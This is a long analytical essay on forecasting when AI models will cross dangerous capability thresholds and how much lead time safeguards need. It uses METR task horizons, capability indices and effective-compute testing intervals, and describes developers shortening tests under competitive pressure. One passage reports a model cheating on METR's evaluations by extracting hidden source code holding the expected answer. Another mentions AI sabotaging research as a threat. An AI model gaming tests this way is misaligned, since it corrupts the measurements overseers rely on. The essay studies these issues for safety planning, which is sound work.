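AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the broadest collection of extreme jumps. It measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress arrived than it would have at the previous rate. If a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump would be 95 years. Of the 38 trends in the collection, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century, including nuclear weapons, which advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

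AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur. They also cover only progress that came early, so they cannot show whether long delays are more common. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of more than ten years. These cases were AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made neural networks popular, and the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

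But ten years is too coarse a measure for lead times. A 16-month jump would ruin the developer's plan, and this collection would not count it as a jump. The lack of a ten-year jump in chess or image recognition is therefore weak evidence about the early tail that matters for safeguards.

### Jumps in AI capability

Recent AI models provide evidence on a more useful scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fits one trend line to the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another to the leading models that came before them. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line started about 4.7 points above the earlier one, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate of about 6 points a year.

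The rate of progress also rose, to 14 points a year, which caused a larger timing error than the initial jump. On the old line, the index would have reached 150 around June 2027. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, about 22 months earlier. In the running example, an error of that size would be almost three standard deviations, which a bell curve would produce about once in 300 forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of capability, including METR's task horizon and a combined mathematics score. It found evidence of a similar break in some of the other measures, so the acceleration does not seem to be only a quirk of the index.

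A smaller jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Anthropic's version of the index to argue that the company made about 8.6 months of progress in two months. By that measure, the model arrived about six and a half months early. A comment on the post quotes a later Anthropic analysis, which placed the model 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. That makes it about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was 1 point above the same trend. The post concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but that it makes very rapid progress more plausible.

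Both jumps, of about 5 and 9 months, would be ordinary errors for a developer whose residual error is already 8 months. The 22-month miss would be larger than ordinary, and it came from a lasting change in the rate of progress, which keeps adding to the error after the initial jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

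A general index may also understate jumps in a particular dangerous ability. The Epoch index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, so a sudden gain in one skill can be hard to see in the total. Mythos Preview, for example, far exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trend for hacking tasks. A developer should look for jumps in the measure that defines its threshold.

Epoch AI's latest forecast interval is lopsided towards faster progress. For a leading model released on 3 December 2026, the trend gives a score of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. At the current rate of progress, the upper end is about five months ahead of the trend and the lower end about three months behind. The interval is based on only 13 leading reasoning models and assumes that the trend continues, so it does not allow for another break in the trend like the one in 2024.

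The evidence therefore supports some extra margin for early arrivals, but it does not establish how the errors are distributed. AI capabilities have had one clear acceleration and a few smaller jumps in about three years, which is too little data to estimate how often such breaks occur. The late tail is even harder to measure because many of the late arrivals have not happened yet.

### Remedies and the data they need

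A developer can avoid assuming any shape by using its past errors directly, as empirical quantiles. If the next error comes from the same source as n earlier ones, the chance that it exceeds the largest of them is

1 / (n + 1)

The developer's worst past forecast was 14 months too late. Its uncorrected forecast for the next threshold is month 28, so a safeguard ready by month 14 would cover an equally bad error. That is a buffer of 10 months before the corrected date. With six past forecasts, this buffer has a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of covering the next arrival, before allowing for the build. A 95% chance requires 19 past errors, and a 99% chance requires 99. The developer would need 59 past errors to be 95% confident that the largest covers at least 95% of future errors.

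Combining the arrival and build records does not solve this problem. Pairing each of the six arrival errors with each of the six build errors gives 36 pairs, and early arrival and overrun add up to more than 12 months in only one of them. The 36 pairs still contain only six different arrival errors, so they don't show that a 12-month lead time is enough 97% of the time.

The Student t-distribution, which gave the developer a lead time of about 17 months, is symmetric, so it does not account for jumps that only bring arrivals forward. Six errors are also too few to estimate how heavy the tails are, since even a sample of 100 would contain, on average, only one error from the worst 1%. With three past errors, the distribution has infinite variance, so Farmer and Lafond used at least four yearly changes for each forecast.

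A lognormal model suits build times, but its estimates are also unreliable when based on few projects. The developer's six finished projects have a log standard deviation of about 0.31. The 90% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.64, which includes the riskier build's 0.5. If the median build time is 11.5 months, as these projects suggest, the 95th percentile could be from 16 to 33 months.

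Cantelli's inequality provides a guarantee for every possible shape, provided that the developer knows the mean and the variance. It states that the chance of an error at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1 / (1 + k²). Setting this equal to the allowed chance of being late gives

k = √(p / (1 − p))

where p is the on-time probability. At 95%, k is √19, or 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a bell curve. The lead time is then 4.36 × 8.94, or 39 months, so the safeguard would have to have been ready 15 months ago. For 99% it would be 89 months.

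The requirement is so large because the inequality has to hold even in the worst case, where the combined error is about 2 months in the developer's favour 95% of the time and 39 months against it the other 5%. Most real errors are more spread out. If the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the requirement to 2.81 standard deviations, or about 25 months. But a large jump could create a second peak, and the lower figure would no longer be valid.

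| Remedy | Lead time for 95% (months) | Weakness with six past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 14.7 | Treats the estimated standard deviation as exact |
| Lognormal build, bell-curve arrival | 14.9 | The log standard deviation could be half or twice the estimate |
| Student t | About 17 | The data cannot show how heavy the tails are |
| Single-peak inequality | 25 | The data cannot rule out a second peak |
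| Cantelli's inequality | 39 | The variance itself is uncertain |
| Largest past error | Not available | Covers the next arrival only 86% of the time |

Cantelli's inequality does not remove the need for data either. With only six past forecasts, the true standard deviation of the arrival error could be as high as 15 months, which would raise the guaranteed lead time from 39 months to 68. The inequality is more useful for checking how much a plan depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution than for setting a date.

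For an ordinary plan, the developer could use a lognormal distribution for the build time and a Student t-distribution for the arrival date, then test the result against a specific jump. If the next threshold arrived 22 months early, as the index score of 150 did relative to the old trend, the AI model would cross it in month 2, before a 12-month build started today could be ready. The developer would have to fall back on vetted access and secure the model against theft before training it further.

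## How does forecast error grow with distance, and when should work begin?

Forecasts are usually less accurate for distant thresholds than for near ones, so a developer should start work earlier than a fixed error of 8 months would suggest. If the error in the arrival date is always one third of the forecast horizon, the hypothetical 12-month build must begin when the forecast arrival date is 29.4 months away to have a 95% chance of being on time. If the developer instead waits for a model to show some lesser ability, that warning may come too late. OpenAI's models took only seven months in 2026 to go from the company's High cybersecurity level to its Critical one.

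### How errors grew for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond also used their backdated forecasts to measure how errors grow with the horizon. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

A random walk with drift models each year's change in cost as the average yearly change, called the drift, plus a random shock drawn from a bell curve. Each shock shifts all later costs, so shocks accumulate over longer horizons. The usual alternative fits a straight line and assumes that costs return to it after each shock. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

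For each forecast, they estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes and extended it into the future. With m = 5, their records allowed 8,212 such forecasts. The model predicts how large the errors should be, measured against the estimated variance of the yearly shocks:

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years. The term τ represents future shocks, which would cause error even with unlimited data. The term τ²/m represents error in the estimated drift. If the drift estimate is off by one unit a year, the forecast is off by τ units after τ years, so the squared error is τ². More data reduce this error, so the term is divided by m. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks, and it equals 2 when m is 5.

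| Horizon (years) | Future shocks (τ) | Drift error (τ²/5) | Mean squared error | Typical error compared with one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 5.0 |

The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, grows more slowly than the horizon at short horizons because good and bad shocks partly cancel. At long horizons, drift error is the largest part of the total, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

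The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year. When they raised m from 4 to 16, forecasts also improved, which suggests that the drift of most technologies was fairly stable. AI forecasters cannot count on the same benefit from older data, since the rate of progress rose in 2024.

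### From an error in level to an error in date

The formula gives an error in level, while a lead time depends on an error in date. Dividing by the growth rate converts one into the other:

error in date = error in level / growth rate

The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year, with shocks of 0.24. Applied to the 37 yearly changes on record, the formula gives a typical error of 0.36 for a two-year forecast. Dividing by the yearly decline of 0.50 converts this to a timing error of 0.72 years, or about nine months. The log cost of solar modules fell by only 0.10 a year, with shocks of 0.15, so a two-year forecast has a typical timing error of more than two years.

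Faster progress therefore reduces the error in the date, but by less than the division suggests, because faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the shocks were roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI follows the same pattern, doubling its speed would nearly double the shocks, so the error in the date would hardly change.

Distance on METR's task horizon is easier to count in doublings. Suppose a capability threshold is five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% task horizon of 320 minutes. The threshold is then 32 times as long, about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, and they give very different dates for reaching the threshold.

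| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Time for five doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 32.3 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 21.5 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 14.6 |

An error in the doubling time repeats with every doubling, so the gap between these dates would be twice as wide for a threshold ten doublings away. Even the middle estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the threshold between 17.6 and 26.4 months away. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. Before METR revised its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the revision made the forecast date almost six months earlier.

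Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's February 2026 figure for the period since 2023 as 122.6 days. By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the tests gave little basis for an upper limit. At four months per doubling, any later threshold would arrive five months later than the 12-hour estimate implies if the true horizon were 5 hours, and ten months earlier if it were 66 hours.

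Cheating was a problem as well as task length. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. At that rate, five doublings take 18 months.

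These figures may not apply to work that can't be scored automatically. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that task horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's and grew far more slowly between June and October. A developer whose threshold concerns independent research should therefore expect to reach it later than METR's trend implies. This objection is weaker for hacking, where success is easier to check.

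### The latest start date

The error in a date forecast from a doubling time is roughly proportional to how far away the date is. An error of one third of that distance is plausible, since METR's fastest rate puts the date 32% closer than its middle rate does, and its slowest rate puts it 50% further away. One third also matches the invented developer's error of 8 months on a date 24 months away.

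Let H be the forecast horizon when work begins. The time left after an average build must cover the combined error:

H − 12 = 1.645 × √((H/3)² + 4²)

The solution is a horizon of 29.4 months. At that horizon, the arrival error is 9.8 months, the combined error is 10.6 months, and the lead time is 17.4 months. If the error grew only with the square root of the horizon, as it does when future shocks dominate, the solution would be 27.6 months.

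With a fixed error of 8 months, work had to begin 26.7 months before the forecast date. The two methods give the same result for a start today, when the error is 8 months under both. They give different dates for when the developer should have started, because the forecast was less accurate when the threshold was further away. A developer deciding what to do today can use the fixed error, but one writing a rule for future thresholds needs the growing error, or it will start almost three months too late.

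If the developer waited six months for a better forecast and the forecast date did not move, the arrival error would fall from 8 months to 6, but the lead time would fall from 12 months to 6. The developer's chance of being on time would drop from 91% to 80%, because each month of waiting shortens the lead time by a month and reduces the arrival error by only a third of a month.

The latest start date moves back quickly as the error becomes a larger share of the horizon. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the developer wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, no start date is early enough once that share exceeds 1/1.645, or about 0.61, because each extra month of distance adds more than a month to the margin the developer needs. For a 99% chance, the limit is about 0.43.

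This limit comes partly from the shape of the curve. At a share of 0.61, a bell curve implies a 5% chance that the model has already crossed the threshold. A lognormal distribution allows only arrivals in the future, so it always gives a start date:

H = median build time × exp(1.645 × √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here s_A and s_B are the log standard deviations of the arrival time and the build time. The formula has the same form as engineers' safety factor for lognormal loads and strengths, with the build time as the load and the forecast horizon as the strength. The invented build takes a median of 11.4 months and has an s_B of 0.32.

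| Arrival error as a share of the horizon | Latest start for 95%, bell curve (months before forecast date) | Latest start for 95%, lognormal (months before forecast date) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| 0.33 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| 0.50 | 69.7 | 27.8 |
| 0.60 | More than 900 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | None | 40.1 |

When the forecast error is as large as the horizon, the lognormal model still gives a start date, but it is more than three times the average build time before the safeguard is expected to be needed. If tests cannot rule out that an AI model is already over the threshold, the bell curve's result, that no start date is early enough, is closer to the truth, and the developer needs an interim measure.

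### Starting on a date or on a capability

A developer can fix a start date in advance or start work when a model reaches a capability trigger, a level of ability set below the threshold. With a trigger, the developer does not have to forecast when the model will reach that level, but still has to estimate how long the model will then take to reach the threshold.

That interval can be short, as it was between OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, treated it as its first model at the High level. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first at the Critical level. A Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate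 as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

If the hypothetical developer had begun its 12-month build when a model reached High, it would on average have finished five months after a model reached Critical, with about an 11% chance of being on time. A seven-month warning gives a 95% chance of finishing on time only for builds of up to about 4.5 months, if the error is one third of the build's length. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, which takes much less time to introduce.

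One interval is weak evidence of how long the next will be. OpenAI also applied the High level as a precaution, so the model may not have had the ability the level describes. The interval between designations is therefore only a rough guide to the interval between abilities.

A trigger for a 12-month build has to be far below the threshold. If the developer rounds the 29.4-month lead time up to 30 months and expects a doubling every four months, the trigger must be 7.5 doublings below the threshold, or about 1/180 of it. For a threshold of 170 hours, about a month of work, the trigger is a task horizon of just under an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 60 minutes in METR's January table, although it would hardly have seemed close to doing a month of work.

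The next table compares the two rules for a second invented threshold, ten doublings away. At four months per doubling, the forecast arrival date is month 40. The fixed rule starts the build in month 10, and the trigger starts it after 2.5 doublings.

| What happens (invented) | Threshold crossed (month) | Time for the build with a fixed date (months) | Time for the build with a trigger (months) |
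|---|---|---|---|
| Progress follows the forecast | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A doubling every three months | 30 | 20 | 22.5 |
| A doubling every six months | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Jump of two doublings in month 6 | 32 | 22 | 26 |
| Jump of two doublings in month 20 | 32 | 22 | 22 |

The trigger gives more time when progress speeds up early, and avoids some needless waiting when progress is slow. It does nothing about a jump that comes after the build has started. Starting on the fixed date or at the trigger, whichever comes first, gives the developer the longer of the two times in every row, at the price of starting too early when progress is slow. (Developers can also base triggers on training compute, which they know before they test a model.)

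All of this assumes that the developer notices when a model reaches the trigger. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

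METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company appears to have crossed it. METR published its report in November. If Cotra is right, outsiders learned of the crossing at least several weeks late, and a safeguard project that waited for the report would have lost as much lead time. METR's evidence also included three internal models better than any the public had seen, so a trigger based on public models would have come later still. A developer should set its trigger low enough to allow for the delay between a model gaining an ability and the company confirming it.

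### Starting early on the wrong safeguard

The risk of building the wrong thing is real, but it is usually a weak reason to delay work. A developer that begins 29 months ahead does not know which attacks its classifiers will face or how people will use its models, so it may have to redo part of the work.

Suppose the invented developer starts 29.4 months ahead, with a 30% chance of needing six more months for rework. If it waits six months instead, it will know enough to build the right safeguard the first time. With the same errors as before, the early start gives a 92% chance of being on time and the later start 86%. Even if the rework were certain, the early start would have the same chance as the later one, because both plans would finish on the same date. Starting early can delay the safeguard only if the rework takes longer than the wait.

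The argument for waiting is therefore mainly about money. Waiting saves 30% of the cost of the rework on average, but adds about six percentage points to the chance of being late. It is worthwhile only if being late costs less than about five times as much as the rework, which might be true for a misuse filter but is very unlikely for protection against theft.

For hardware, waiting can be better than starting early. A developer that builds a data centre to the wrong design may spend longer rebuilding it than it would have spent waiting for a better design. Early work can also take engineers away from a safeguard that the developer needs sooner. In those cases it makes sense to start with the parts that any design would require, such as tests, logging and a list of who can access the model, and to wait until the design is firmer before signing the construction contract.

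Doing the research early also reduces how much warning a trigger must give. Anthropic needed only three months for its ASL-3 safeguards once it had done much of the research. If the invented developer finished its research early and left a three-month final stage, with an error of one month, it would need 4.6 months' warning for a 95% chance of finishing on time, so the seven months between High and Critical would have been enough.

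## Should the buffer be counted in months or in training compute?

A developer should set its lead time in months, because engineers build safeguards in calendar time. It should use training compute to decide when to test a model and when to stop training it. Developers' policies have mostly used compute for testing, and readers can easily mistake the testing intervals for lead times. The best-known interval, a fourfold increase in effective compute, takes only about five to seven months at the growth rates Anthropic has estimated, while the hypothetical developer needs 12 months just to build its safeguard.

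### How developers estimate effective compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts that number for better methods. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in technique. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a model trained with it has twice as much effective compute as actual compute.

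To estimate it, a developer can train several models with the old method, each with a different amount of compute, and record their losses. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It usually falls along a smooth curve as compute rises:

loss = a × compute^(−b)

The developer chooses a and b to fit the results, then finds the point on the curve that matches the new model's loss. If that loss is a fraction r of the old model's, effective compute has grown by a factor of

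K = r^(−1/b)

Suppose b is 0.05 and the new model's loss is 10% lower, so r is 0.9. Then K is 0.9^(−20), or 8.2. If the developer used three times as much actual compute, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.7.

The answer depends heavily on the fitted curve. With b at 0.06, the same drop in loss gives a factor of 5.8, and with b at 0.04 it gives 14. A developer with a sixfold buffer would have used nearly all of it under the first estimate and exceeded it by a factor of more than two under the second.

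A model's average loss on general text may also be a poor guide to a specific danger. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic therefore planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It described the method as an open research question and said it might switch to a different metric.

### Testing intervals in developers' policies

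Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a testing interval and a safety buffer. The testing interval limited how much a model could improve between tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The safety buffer was the gap between the level that triggered a warning in testing and the level that would be dangerous, and Anthropic aimed for a factor of six.

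The buffer was larger than the interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. In the worst case, a model just below the warning level would grow fourfold before its next test. It would still be a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, below the dangerous level. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated, that margin would last about six weeks.

Neither number included time to build safeguards. Anthropic committed instead to pause training if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, and to resume only once they were. In 2026 it made this commitment dependent on its competitors' behaviour. The pause was meant to provide the time to build the safeguards, whereas a lead time is meant to make the pause unnecessary.

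Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in 2024 but dropped the sixfold buffer. Under version 2.0, it would run a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. It counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect. In place of the buffer, staff had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of tests.

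In a review of the first year, written when it made these changes, Anthropic said that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Setting a sixfold buffer is difficult because a developer has to find a test that a model passes with one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, and nobody has yet observed a model at that level. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

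According to the review, Anthropic lengthened the interval because it concluded that a three-month rule encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late because the extra time let them draw out more of the model's abilities.

Anthropic has used a calendar schedule since February 2026, when it promised in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its measures against them. Version 3.4, from July, has no compute interval or buffer. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules govern reports, so they do not directly limit how much a model can improve between tests.

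Anthropic also changed how it measures its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In version 2.0, the threshold corresponded to effective compute growing about 1,000-fold in a year instead of the usual 35-fold. Version 3.4 uses overall capabilities as the measure, and effective compute appears only in an example.

### Converting a multiple into months

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(months/12) over a given number of months. Setting this equal to the buffer and solving for the months gives

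months = 12 × ln(buffer) / ln(g)

The last column of the table works in the other direction and shows the multiple that equals the hypothetical developer's 14.7-month lead time.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | What could produce it | Fourfold buffer lasts (months) | Sixfold buffer lasts (months) | Multiple equal to 14.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | More training compute alone | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7 |
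| 15x | Compute 5x, better algorithms 3x | 6.1 | 7.9 | 28 |
| 30x | The same, plus post-training 2x | 4.9 | 6.3 | 64 |
| 300x | Compute 5x, catch-up progress 60x | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1,080 |

The first three rates are close to the components of Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic used published estimates of 4.2x a year for training compute and 2.8x for more efficient algorithms. It added an informal estimate of 3x for post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run. The product is about 35x a year. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index accelerated in 2024, after this period ends, so current growth may be faster.

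The 300x rate is much less certain for a leading developer because it depends on high estimates of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers that are behind can train on the outputs of earlier models and copy methods that already work, but the leader cannot do this for an ability that no model has yet. The 300x rate is more relevant to a developer that is behind, or to a government asking how soon many companies will have a dangerous ability.

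The table also shows the effect of mistaking a testing interval for a lead time. At 15x a year, a developer that used a fourfold interval as its lead time would have 6.1 months and a 75% chance of being on time, well below its 95% target. If it instead started its 12-month build only when a model was fourfold below the threshold, it would finish almost six months late on average.

### Advantages of counting compute

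A buffer counted in compute, like a capability trigger, adjusts when scaling speeds up. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threshold 24 months away is at 15², or 225, times the effective compute of today's models. If growth then rises to 30-fold a year, models reach that threshold in only 19 months. Until someone updated the forecast, a developer counting in months would still believe it had two years. If it tested every six months, effective compute would also grow 5.5-fold between tests instead of 3.9-fold.

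The developer can also control compute, unlike time, by choosing how large a training run will be or stopping it early. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed stronger protection against theft and that protection was not in place, Anthropic would not train another model with the same effective compute or more. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

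### What training compute misses

A fixed multiple gives the least time when progress is fastest. When growth rises from 15x to 300x a year, a fourfold buffer shrinks from 6.1 months to 2.9, but vetting customers or installing hardware takes just as long. To keep a 14.7-month lead time, the developer would have to raise its multiple from 28 to 1,080. It would need to know the growth rate to do this, so a developer that counts in compute still needs a forecast in months.

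Yearly averages also obscure the jumps in compute between models. Developers train large models in separate runs, and a single run can use up the whole buffer. Suppose the hypothetical developer's next model will have ten times the effective compute of its last one, and the run takes 100 days at a steady pace. The new model will match the old one's compute after about 10 days, then reach four times that amount after 40 days and six times after 60. A sixfold buffer, which would last almost eight months at 15x a year, is therefore used up 50 days after the new model matches the old one. Tests during the run help, but an unfinished model may perform worse than expected for its compute, as Anthropic noted in 2023.

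Developers can make a model more capable after its main training run with little extra training compute. For this reason, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it so. Better prompts, software tools and more inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, can have a similar effect. The first reasoning models gained much of their advantage from post-training and from working longer on each answer. Counting only the compute used in the main training run would have missed most of that improvement.

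Some of these gains can come after the developer's last test, for example if a thief copies a model that passed and then improves it. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it included headroom for such gains but considered their size very difficult to estimate.

A developer could broaden effective compute to include all these sources of ability, as Anthropic did in its 35-fold estimate. But a broader measure depends more on testing the finished model, because the gain from a new post-training method, unlike actual compute, is not known before a run starts. A fully adjusted figure would be another measure of capability, like METR's task horizon, and would lose much of compute's advantage as an early warning.

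### Whichever limit comes first

It makes sense to set limits for tests in both compute and months, and to test when either limit is reached. The compute limit catches a large training run, and the time limit catches gradual improvements to a model that is already trained. The two limits in version 2.0, fourfold growth and six months, coincide when effective compute grows 16-fold a year. Excluding post-training, Anthropic's estimates imply growth of about 12-fold a year. At that rate a fourfold increase would take 6.7 months, so the time limit would usually come slightly earlier, though the compute limit would come first during a large run.

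The combination still leaves a gap, because a model can approach both limits at once. If the main training improves by just under fourfold and post-training contributes six months of progress at 3x a year, the total is

4 × √3 = 6.9

That exceeds the sixfold buffer of 2023. With the original three-month limit, the total would have been 5.3, within the buffer. Anthropic therefore allowed larger steps between tests at the same time as it dropped the margin meant to absorb them. Better tests may have justified this, but a developer that wants both better tests and a margin should set its compute limit to account for the combined growth.

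The developer should use both units, planning the build in months and capping effective compute until the safeguard is ready. In the running example, covering 95% of the arrival error takes 13.2 months. Effective compute grows 15x a year, so it would grow by a factor of 19.7 in that time. The threshold is 225 times today's effective compute, so the cap is 225 / 19.7, or 11.4 times today's level.

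| Growth in effective compute (invented) | Cap reached (month) | Safeguard ready if on schedule (month) | Pause in scaling (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15x a year, as forecast | 10.8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 30x a year | 8.6 | 12 | 3.4 |

With the cap, faster scaling means the developer pauses for longer instead of going without a safeguard. This calculation treats the whole 8-month arrival error as uncertainty about how much compute the threshold requires. If part of the error comes from not knowing how fast compute will grow, the cap removes that part and can be set somewhat higher.

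The cap does not limit post-training, so the developer still has to test at regular intervals while it waits. The cap also applies only to the developer's own models. If a safeguard has to protect against every company's models, as DNA synthesis screening does, one developer's pause does not give the people building the safeguard more time.

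## Do planned lead times survive commercial and competitive pressure?

Planned lead times often shrink under pressure. In 2025 and 2026, leading AI developers shortened their tests, narrowed the standard for safeguards, and withdrew or qualified promises to wait for them. They also paused training several times in 2026, but usually after an incident and for no more than a few weeks.

A developer can lose lead time even if its forecast was right. Managers may bring a release forward, accept a weaker safeguard as ready, or move the people building the safeguard to other work.

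### Earlier releases and shorter tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days to examine o3 in 2025, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. They described less thorough work with fewer resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI's o3 matched the best virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge years before experts expected it.

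A few days may not be enough to find a dangerous ability. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. OpenAI had also promised to train its models further for dangerous tasks and then test them, which shows what a determined attacker could get out of them. The Financial Times found that it had done this only for older, less capable models.

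OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that its tests had to keep up because the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. It said experts would still carry out slower, deeper checks.

That argument is fair for tests that a computer can score but weaker for laboratory trials, which take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, as Anthropic found with biological risks. Shorter tests leave less time between noticing that a model has crossed a threshold and releasing it, though they do not change when it crosses, and a developer whose safeguard is late needs that time most.

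### A lower standard for "ready"

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the safeguards. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic judged that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. It also said that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from AI that automates research was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft.

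Those reasons concern the threat, but Anthropic was also short of time. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, describes the confusion over the standard in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some staff thought it required protection even against technical employees with authorised access to the model. Karnofsky calls that goal unrealistic in the time the company ended up having. He thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

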